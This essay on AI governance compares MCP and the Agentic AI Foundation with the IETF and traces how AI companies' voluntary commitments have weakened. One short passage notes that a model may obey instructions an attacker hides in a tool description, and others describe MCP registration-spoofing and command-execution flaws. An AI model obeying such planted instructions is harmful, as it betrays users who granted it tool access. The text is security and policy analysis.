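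These judgments may be biased by hindsight, because anyone filling in such a table already knows how each norm fared and can easily conclude that a surviving norm must have suited somebody with money. The three healthy norms also have sanctions behind them today, so the table can't show whether interests or sanctions mattered more. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and the nine cases leave most of those combinations empty. None of the nine had strong technical enforcement from the start while going against the interests of the people paying. Such a case would be the best test between Lessig's explanation and the economic one.

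The cases are also related. Google appears in the histories of cookies, encryption, email and crawlers, and the opening to commercial traffic in 1995 affected nearly every row, so one cause may be counted several times. Norms that faded before anybody wrote about them are missing. Vermeer looked beyond the internet to nuclear technology, encryption products and genetic engineering, and found that consensus on norms was important in each, but he picked his examples mainly because influential people were already citing them. The most useful comparison would be a second global network with different founders. OSI might have become one, but it never carried enough traffic to show whether its norms would have lasted longer.

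## Who controls the protocols for AI agents

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with other software, need protocols of their own. Anthropic released the most widely used one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. Like TCP/IP, MCP lets programs from different makers work together and becomes more useful to its users with each new adopter. But public money supported the internet's protocols for decades, whereas private companies developed MCP in months, and employees of a few of those companies have the final say over it.

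### One tool call from start to finish

The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that a model without tools can only tell users what to do and can't see the results. Before MCP, developers might have had to write a separate connector for each pair of application and tool, so five applications and 100 tools could need 500 connectors. With a shared format, each of the 105 programs needs to support MCP only once.

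In MCP, a server is a small program that offers tools to agents. For example, an assistant asked to book a call for Thursday afternoon might have access to an MCP server for the user's calendar.

1. The assistant's application contains an MCP client, which asks the server what tools it has. The server returns two, "find_free_time" and "create_event", each with a description in plain English and a list of the inputs it needs.
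2. The application gives these descriptions to the model along with the user's request.
3. The model can't run a tool itself. It produces a short structured text that names "find_free_time" and gives Thursday's date.
4. The client sends this to the server in MCP's format, with proof that the user has granted access. The server checks the proof and looks up the calendar.
5. The server returns the answer, that 2 pm to 3 pm is free. The client adds this to the text the model is working from, and the model calls "create_event" in the same way.

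MCP's designers first had in mind a server that ran on the user's own computer and kept one continuous connection, or session, with the application. The July 2026 version removed these sessions (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). Each request is now independent of the others, so a large service can run many copies of its server and any copy can respond.

Soria Parra and Delimarsky report in *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026) that monthly downloads of MCP's software kits rose from almost none at launch to more than 90 million in November 2025 and more than 700 million a year later. Downloads greatly overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download a kit again each time they rebuild a program. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 possible MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after launch. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar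 number of hosts.

Anthropic's competitors also adopted MCP early. OpenAI began supporting it in March 2025. Google's Agent2Agent and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, both released that spring, instead let agents communicate with each other.

### Eight companies and a foundation

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects. Block, a payments company, contributed an agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project. By 22 October 2026 the AAIF hosted ten projects, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026).

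In October 2026, Bucknall and colleagues examined how the Agentic AI Foundation works. Its members pay for different tiers, and its charter limits the top tier, platinum, to eight members. The same eight have filled it since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation lists the platinum fee as $350,000 but marks the tier as not available. Gold membership costs $200,000.

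Each platinum member appoints one person to the technical committee and one to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews new projects. Gold members together elect one person to the board. Nobody else has a seat on either body. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October that it had 305 members, so fewer than 3% of them fill eight of the nine board seats.

The Linux Foundation told The Stack that the AAIF would have a similar set-up to its PyTorch Foundation, which supports software for building AI models, and its Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). All three do sell tiers of membership, but Bucknall and colleagues found that the other two give smaller members and developers more seats on the board:

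| Group | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum members | One seat each, eight members at most | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold members | One seat in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver members | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | Heads of two technical bodies and two elected developers | One associate member and one technical representative |

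During a three-year start-up period, the AAIF's charter also lets any platinum member that has contributed a project veto changes to the charter, new policies, additional projects and any increase in the number of platinum places. Bucknall and colleagues named Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power, and found no such period in the other two funds.

### Lead maintainers for life

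MCP has its own contributors and rules, and the foundation's board doesn't write it. The protocol is fairly open by the early internet's standard, since anyone may read the specification, implement it for free and propose changes.

Six core maintainers of the Model Context Protocol vote on proposals, and two lead maintainers can veto any decision. The rules describe a lead maintainer by an old open-source term, "Benevolent Dictator for Life". The protocol's contributor ladder, which defines each role, calls the position a lifetime appointment reserved for the project's founders. If one lead maintainer leaves, the other picks the successor.

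Lead maintainers also appoint and remove the core maintainers, and only lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules. Two-thirds of the core maintainers must then approve the change, as must the Linux Foundation company that holds the project. The core maintainers' vote is a weak check because the lead maintainers can remove them.

The Model Context Protocol governance rules, as they stood on 3 December 2026, reserve no seats for companies and treat every maintainer as an individual. But both lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Soria Parra is a founding lead, and Delimarsky joined him in the role in April, when the project also made an Amazon engineer a core maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The other founding lead, Justin Spahr-Summers, has left the post, so a "lifetime" appointment as lead maintainer is one with no set end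 date.

Bucknall and colleagues found that all of MCP's leaders worked for the eight platinum companies. One of the two lead maintainers also chaired the foundation's technical committee, and a core maintainer co-chaired it. Another core maintainer sat on both that committee and the governing board.

### How the IETF chooses and removes its leaders

A committee of volunteers still chooses the IETF's leaders, an approach the IETF adopted after the revolt of 1992. Each year the IETF draws the committee's ten members at random from volunteers who have participated recently enough, for example by attending three of the last five meetings. The ten choose people to fill vacancies on the IESG, the IAB and the board of the company that handles the IETF's administration, mostly for two-year terms.

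Participants can also remove a leader early. If 20 people who meet the same test sign a petition, the IETF forms a recall committee by another random draw, which can remove the leader by a three-quarters vote. Bucknall and colleagues found no way for the wider community to remove a leader of MCP or the AAIF.

The IETF is formally open, but influence within it is uneven. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis finding that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. Large companies pay employees to take part full time, although all participants officially speak for themselves. Critics also say that a confrontational style of argument keeps non-profit groups away. Only thousands of people take part in designing protocols that billions use.

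The authorship figures make control look more concentrated than it is. A tenth of a community that size is still hundreds of people, and writing a draft doesn't give anyone the right to appoint a leader. A company that sends more people to meetings has more names in the draw for the nominating committee, but IETF rules limit each employer to two of the ten places.

Other software projects hold their leaders to account without a lottery like the IETF's. Contributors to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud software, elect all seven members of its steering committee for two-year terms. Kubernetes' *Announcing the 2026 Steering Committee Election Results* (2026) reports that three seats were up for election in 2026. PyTorch's lead maintainer has powers like those of MCP's, but a large enough majority of PyTorch's core maintainers can remove that person.

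### A weak way to register

Bucknall and colleagues also argue that MCP could need the same kind of slow and costly security repairs as the internet did. Their clearest example is how MCP registers clients. When an agent needs private data such as a calendar, MCP uses OAuth, an IETF standard that lets a program act for a user without getting the user's password. Normally the program's developer registers it with the service in advance. But an MCP client may need to connect to a server its developer has never heard of. The March 2025 specification therefore relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client registers itself when it first connects.

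This is hard to do safely. If a server accepts registrations without proper checks, an attacker can register under a familiar name with their own return address. When a user recognises the name and clicks "approve", the server sends the access code to the attacker. Many developers of MCP servers lacked the expertise to prevent such problems. Zhou and colleagues, whose study Bucknall's group cites, found a flaw in the registration process of 96.6% of the servers they tested.

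The November 2025 specification moved to a better method, in which the client's identifier is a web address where its maker publishes a description of the client. An impostor would need control of that address. But the maintainers kept the old method as a fallback because many clients and servers supported nothing else. MCP was one year old and already had to keep a known weakness for compatibility, much as web software kept "export-grade" encryption long after anyone needed it.

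Some of the danger lies outside the protocol. A model may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's description, and no registration method can prevent that. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers update models every few months, so this problem could improve or worsen faster than any comparable problem on the internet, where attackers usually tricked people.

They worry that a lead maintainer could favour an employer's products, or neglect a security measure the employer disliked, and that outsiders could do little about it. They say the conditions for a serious security deficit in MCP exist, but not that it already has one. They also don't claim that anyone has abused their authority, that MCP's decisions have been bad for users, or that the AAIF should copy the IETF.

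### The case for concentrated control

The maintainers had reasons for these rules. In *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, Soria Parra (2025) rejected electing new leads because elections could be slow and disruptive, and thought that letting every maintainer propose amendments could make governance unstable. According to the contributor ladder, a small core group keeps the design coherent as the project grows.

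The internet's history gives some support to the case for letting a small group control a protocol. OSI's many national delegations produced overly complex standards, while a small group of researchers designed TCP/IP with money from the US Defense Department. The IETF community did not begin choosing its leaders through a committee of volunteers until more than twenty years after ARPANET started. Bucknall and colleagues accept that central control might help security, since a lead maintainer could impose a fix that a divided community would delay.

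An episode from April 2026 makes that last benefit look less certain. The security company OX Security reported that when an application starts an MCP server on the user's computer, the official software kits pass a command from the settings file to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who could change the file could then run any program they chose. One proposed fix was to start only verified servers. Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because applications were responsible for protecting their settings. Anthropic's position is defensible, and the fix would have broken the way every existing local server starts. But the episode shows that people with the power to impose a disruptive security measure may still decide against it.

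Bucknall and colleagues point out that only the foundation's start-up period has an end date, and that just two people can propose a change to MCP's own rules. This is their answer to defenders who might say that control will loosen once MCP stops changing so fast. Unhappy developers are free to copy the specification and start a rival, but the companies most able to support one already belong to the AAIF. Users who have never contributed would have no say either way.

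Speed and coherence are good reasons for giving someone the final say, but not for making that person impossible to replace. PyTorch has both a final decision-maker and a way to remove them.

### The foundation's answer

David Nalley of Amazon chairs the AAIF's governing board. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026) described its job as keeping MCP and the other projects from developing under the proprietary control of a few companies. He pointed out that anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings and that members at every level can join its seven working groups. He also cited MCP Apps, which lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, though each could have promoted its own version.

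That cooperation between rivals is an achievement. OpenAI said that no single company would control the direction of AGENTS.md, and the foundation's board fits that description because eight companies share power on it. But any one of three companies can block a change to the charter, and lower-tier members have little say over any of the eight.

MCP's procedures have become more predictable since October. On 11 November, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* that new versions would come out every March and September. In the month before a release, the maintainers will accept only fixes for critical security problems and serious defects, and the core maintainers must vote on each. This gives outside developers more warning of changes, but the same people still decide what to change.

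### Agent identity and official standards

The next large decision is how an agent proves who it is and whom it acts for. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon* reports that maintainers meeting in Amsterdam in September repeatedly called this the biggest unresolved problem. Companies built their access controls for employees, who go through a slow approval and then keep broad access for a long time. An agent needs permission quickly, for one narrow task, and its owner must be able to withdraw that permission at once. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) made agent identity one of the project's priorities.

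A new chokepoint could form if servers come to accept only agents that a few companies vouch for. Those companies would have power similar to what browser makers have over certificate authorities.

Governments have begun working on the same questions. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on agent standards. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about agent identity by 2 April, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) lists the programme's other aims as supporting open-source protocols and American participation in international standards bodies. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page says industry should lead, and gives "cementing U.S. dominance" as a goal.

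In October NIST joined the AAIF as an associate member, a free tier with no vote. In the internet's early years, the US government also left most design decisions to the engineers, but it was funding their work and could have withdrawn the money.

MCP's permission rules rest partly on standards the IETF wrote for other purposes. Besides OAuth, MCP uses an IETF method that ties a permission to one server, so that a malicious server can't use that permission to get into another. The IETF developed these standards through a more open process, but MCP's maintainers choose which ones to adopt.

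The ITU has started writing agent standards too, including a March 2025 document on requirements for agents and ways to evaluate them. States have more influence there than in the AAIF. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that official bodies that follow their traditional procedures may lose to companies that work faster, as OSI's committees lost to TCP/IP.

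## The case for setting AI norms early, and the objections

Woods reports, under the heading "Act early", that David Clark thinks the question of how AI agents should identify themselves is "still up for grabs". Clark says the internet never fully solved identity, and that people can still send email in someone else's name. He asks about agents, "If they harm you, can you sue them?" He also says that regulators came to the internet too late and knew too little, and that governments are moving faster on AI because they have realised this.

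Spelled out, the argument for acting early has five premises:

1. A technical community has unusual freedom to set norms while little is at stake.
2. The choices it makes in that period tend to last.
3. Correcting them later is expensive.
4. AI still has such a period, at least in some areas.
5. AI researchers can coordinate well enough to use it.

If all five claims hold, researchers should agree on norms now, before governments and large companies decide without their input. The internet's history bears on the first three claims, but the other two are about AI and need evidence from AI.

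### Freedom and low stakes

The Defense Department funded the internet's engineers but supervised them little, mostly because few people outside cared what they did. Vermeer points out that the early internet posed no overt risk to human safety or national security. AI has come with warnings about both from the beginning. He therefore recommends the internet's model only for AI that poses minimal risks. Governments could fund that research and let private bodies set the rules by consensus. He looks to the control of nuclear technology for AI that could do broad harm and needs scarce equipment, and to the example of genetic engineering for dangerous AI that many people could build.

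Vermeer wrote in 2024 that descriptions of catastrophic AI risk lacked the detail of those for nuclear war. Developers have since become less willing to call the risk small. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low". It added that such tests couldn't prove the risks were high either. Even so, without a strong argument that risks are low, the most capable models fall outside the category for which Vermeer recommends the internet's approach, though that approach may still suit a format for exchanging calendar entries.

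Higher stakes make early action more urgent, because people can live with spam but might not recover from an engineered epidemic. But they also give governments a good reason not to leave the decision to engineers.

### Which early choices last

The internet's early technical choices have lasted much better than its norms. Short IP addresses and email's lack of sender checks still cause trouble more than forty years later. Of the seven norms in this history that engineers had in place early, five weakened. A format persists because everyone who uses it has to change together, while a company can abandon a promise about its conduct by editing a web page.

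The argument is therefore strongest for AI's shared formats. After one year, the Model Context Protocol was already keeping a weak registration method for compatibility. The argument is weaker for the models themselves, because developers replace them every few months.

Some decisions are also harder to correct later than others, as the late success of HTTPS and the slow progress of IPv6 showed. Two kinds of decision about AI look hard to reverse. One is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because nobody can recall the copies. Vermeer notes that the US government failed to stop encryption software from spreading, and warns policymakers against relying on control over software or weights. The other is signing permissive military contracts. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) reports a Google researcher's prediction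 that such agreements will set a precedent for more capable systems and be much harder to tighten later. But contracts are easier to change than the internet's addressing system, and OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of its own military agreement after a public backlash.

Early choices can also be wrong, which is half of the Collingridge dilemma. Clark says he expected hackers but did not foresee manipulation by companies with market power. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research group GovAI make a similar point about AI companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks. They doubt that today's versions will stay fit for purpose and advise the industry not to settle on one approach too early.

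They favour agreeing early on procedures, such as who may inspect a model and how people can change a rule, over agreeing early on technical limits. The internet gives some support for this, because its healthiest early norm, making standards in the open, was a procedure.

### Whether powerful interests have already arrived

Public money let the internet's designers ignore revenue for two decades, but AI developers had no such period. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose private backers had committed $1 billion, and its founders wrote that freedom from financial obligations would help them concentrate on benefiting people (OpenAI, 2015). OpenAI (2024) disclosed that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. By early 2017, its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. They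 decided to create a for-profit company because they did not think donors would give that much.

The need for capital reduces AI researchers' leverage. On the early internet, someone with an idea for a service could start by writing software for two computers. AI researchers who dislike their employer's policy can resign, but they can't train a rival to its best model without billions in funding. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, cites Stanford figures showing that industry released all but three of several dozen significant models in 2022.

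States have also paid attention to AI early, though this hasn't always led to restraint. "The whole world is watching," says Clark, who describes AI regulation as taking years where internet regulation took decades. But *Silicon Sovereigns* describes governments outside the European Union as wary of new laws that might weaken their competitive advantage. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. When the series reached Paris in February 2025, its hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and the essay compares parts of it to a trade fair.

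People have also adopted AI far faster than the internet, which had about 70,000 hosts after two decades. In March 2024, about fifteen months after ChatGPT opened to the public, OpenAI reported that hundreds of millions of people used its free version every day. This leaves much less time to notice a mistake before many people depend on it.

The quiet early period is over for the most capable models and their military use. Clark's hope is narrower, since it concerns agent identity and a market he doesn't expect one company to win. But eight companies already hold most of the board seats at the foundation that hosts MCP. The closest comparison is probably the internet of the early 1990s, when commercial interests had arrived but engineers could still rewrite the procedures.

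### Whether researchers can coordinate

The best precedent for coordination comes from biology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that modified microbes might cause cancer. Several leading researchers stopped their own work, and a committee then asked laboratories everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments. Vermeer cites a recollection that academic and industrial laboratories all complied. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that the work should resume under specific restrictions, and US guidelines included much of what they recommended.

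These scientists kept their freedom when the stakes were high, partly because they raised the alarm themselves, so low stakes aren't strictly necessary. Vermeer attributes their success to a small community, broad agreement about the danger, and a discussion that stayed on technical safety. When it became possible to edit the genes of human embryos, more people and money were involved, and the arguments were largely ethical. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known of his work and hadn't stopped it. A court sent him to prison for three years.

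AI looks more like the embryo case. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where they agreed on 23 principles. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that an arms race in autonomous weapons should be avoided. Leading researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI endorsed the principles. But the principles included no penalties, and no one was appointed to judge whether a company had cut corners. In 2023 the institute published a call for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Vermeer writes that AI developers promptly ignored it, as did many of the people who had written or signed it.

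Companies have coordinated better on less burdensome measures. In September 2023, Anthropic voluntarily published a policy for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund count a total of 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. This is about as close as AI has come to a norm cascade.

### OpenAI's openness

OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. The company has since given safety as its reason for publishing less. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, told Elon Musk in an email that as they got closer to building AI it would "make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. OpenAI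 released the email while fighting a lawsuit from Musk, so it had a reason to choose one that helped its case. In a 2023 interview with The Verge, quoted by downes.ca, Sutskever said of the original policy, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing an extremely powerful system would be unwise.

Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive now wanted a new open-source strategy. That August, OpenAI published the weights of two models, though not its best ones.

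OpenAI's fear about safety may have been sincere, but its secrecy also protected a very expensive investment, and the two motives are hard to tell apart. A competitor's release made that secrecy commercially awkward and weakened the safety case for withholding models of similar ability.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and dozens resigned. Google did not renew the contract, and in June it released a set of principles, which Kelleher (2018) describes in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google's *AI Principles* ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

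Google dropped its list of promises in February 2025. Its post *Responsible AI* announced new principles, arguing that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that there was a global competition for leadership in it, and that democracies should lead. Companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore, it said, work together on AI that "supports national security". The post did not mention the earlier promises. When AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred the agency to the post, according to Fortune (2025).

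Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google then reached an agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026, while its own researchers were protesting. The agreement permits "any lawful" use. Nolan reports that it also includes wording that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. According to Nolan, experts think this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One lawyer read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevented a lawful use.

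About a thousand employees signed a letter against the deal. An engineer who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists where employees used to organise. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, spent two months trying to prevent the deal and later resigned. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted the company's principles "haven't changed". Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that a second engineer, Sofia Liguori, left over military work in October.

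Some of the 2018 norm survives. The Next Web reports that Google withdrew from a Pentagon drone-swarm project after an ethics review, and says the company distinguishes between selling access to tools and building weapons. Outsiders can't check which category a particular use on a classified network falls into.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test gives different results for two companies that signed similar terms. Altman apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" look of OpenAI's agreement after customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. His apology is a sign that the norm still has some force. Google evidently felt no need to apologise. It told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military, and it said much the same publicly in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

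### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to put stronger safeguards against misuse and theft in place if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons. It also promised to pause development if it couldn't do so in time. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause.

The company gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. It would eventually need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone, and it cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". It also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the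 lead. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund think this collective action problem is real. They also found that the promise had been weaker than it looked. A footnote had always let Anthropic relax its safeguards in an extreme emergency, and the policy's second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. The old rules also gave Anthropic a motive to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive duties. Williams and Freund prefer an honest change to a promise the company wouldn't keep, though they expect the change to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers take the harsher view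 that Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic kept the safeguards it had introduced in May 2025. It also began publishing risk reports every three to six months, including on some models it uses only internally. It still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress. By 26 May Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

### Which commitments have a sanction behind them

The heaviest penalty in this record was for keeping a commitment. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products.

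Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August a judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Alexandra Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The vote was two to one, and Anthropic was considering a further challenge (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

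The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Still, the norm has clearly weakened. Nolan notes that Google can now say that refusing such terms carries serious legal and business risks, and that most of its competitors have accepted them.

OpenAI's openness, the Asilomar principles and Google's pledge depended entirely on reputation and the staff's willingness to protest. The newer safety policies are in a stronger position because legislators copied them. California, New York and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own published plan. The fines give legal force to promises that began as voluntary, though they may also encourage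 companies to promise less. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so the law probably doesn't enforce everything in its voluntary policy.

Companies have also begun to admit outside evaluators, starting with Anthropic in October 2026 and OpenAI in November. Anthropic's February policy had already provided for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. But as Williams and Freund explain, it required independent review of a risk report only if the model was extremely capable and the company had heavily redacted the report. Outside evaluators can't fine anyone, and a company that disliked their findings could presumably end the arrangement.

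The EU's powers don't depend on a company's consent. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

The internet's record supports a more modest case for setting norms early. Voluntary norms rarely restrained companies for long once following them became expensive, but legislators could draw on norms that companies had already written down and tried.

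### Who should write the norms

Even if a technical community could set lasting norms, it might not be the right group to do so. In *AI Needs You*, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, argues that democratically determined values should guide AI and that it should "serve purpose, not profit". She draws lessons from the space race, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the internet, and rejects the usual comparison with the atomic bomb. In the internet's history, she praises the unglamorous committee work that produced ICANN. Her best example is Britain's rules on IVF, which let licensed scientists study human embryos but banned experiments on them more than two weeks after fertilisation. Politicians and experts settled that limit through public debate, and the law enforced it.

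*Silicon Sovereigns* calls Harding's comparisons "curious examples", because private companies now dominate space flight and the internet's openness also helped companies spread surveillance tools. The essay adds that limits on fertility treatment are easier to agree on because its purpose is unusually clear. It also points out that Harding's stories depend heavily on exceptional politicians, although her message is that ordinary citizens should take part. These criticisms of the comparisons are fair, but they do less to weaken her claim that inventors shouldn't decide alone. She says from experience that few people in the industry readily accept they might be wrong.

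Milton Mueller draws nearly the opposite lesson from ICANN. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* summarises his warning that states often turn technologies into weapons or put their surveillance uses ahead of the public good. He would rather explore multistakeholder bodies, industry self-regulation or new transnational arrangements. As evidence, he notes that ICANN has stayed neutral under pressure, for example by refusing to remove Russian domain names after the invasion of Ukraine.

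The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports Mueller's suspicion of states, but his remedy is harder to apply to AI. ICANN can make rules because a domain is worth almost nothing outside the shared root, and AI has no shared system that every developer must join. The supply of specialised chips is the closest equivalent, but states already restrict it through export controls. Vermeer doubts that controlling hardware would work if people could eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

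Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vint Cerf, now at Google, propose an "IETF for AI" in BLOG@CACM's *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution*. This body would write common standards for agents and models to communicate, and neutral registries would manage shared resources such as agents' identifiers. They argue that TCP/IP won trust because no company or government owned it, while a handful of large companies control AI. The proposal suits the problem Clark raises, and a registry would at least let people trace an agent to someone responsible. But the new body couldn't make a developer pause training or refuse a military contract, just as the IETF couldn't make Netscape change a default. The proposal also leaves out that TCP/IP had a single government customer while its designers were working out the basics.

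Others look to the UN's experience with the internet. Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, wanted civil society and poorer countries involved from the beginning. But according to a UN count cited in *Silicon Sovereigns*, seven rich countries belonged to all of the prominent efforts at international AI governance, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none.

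The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with a second due in New York in May 2027. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) recommend that the dialogue leave technical standards to existing bodies, as the World Summit on the Information Society did. They also repeat the main complaint about that summit, that it produced much discussion and few tangible results. They want governments and companies to make specific commitments at the new dialogue, and someone to publicly track whether they keep them.
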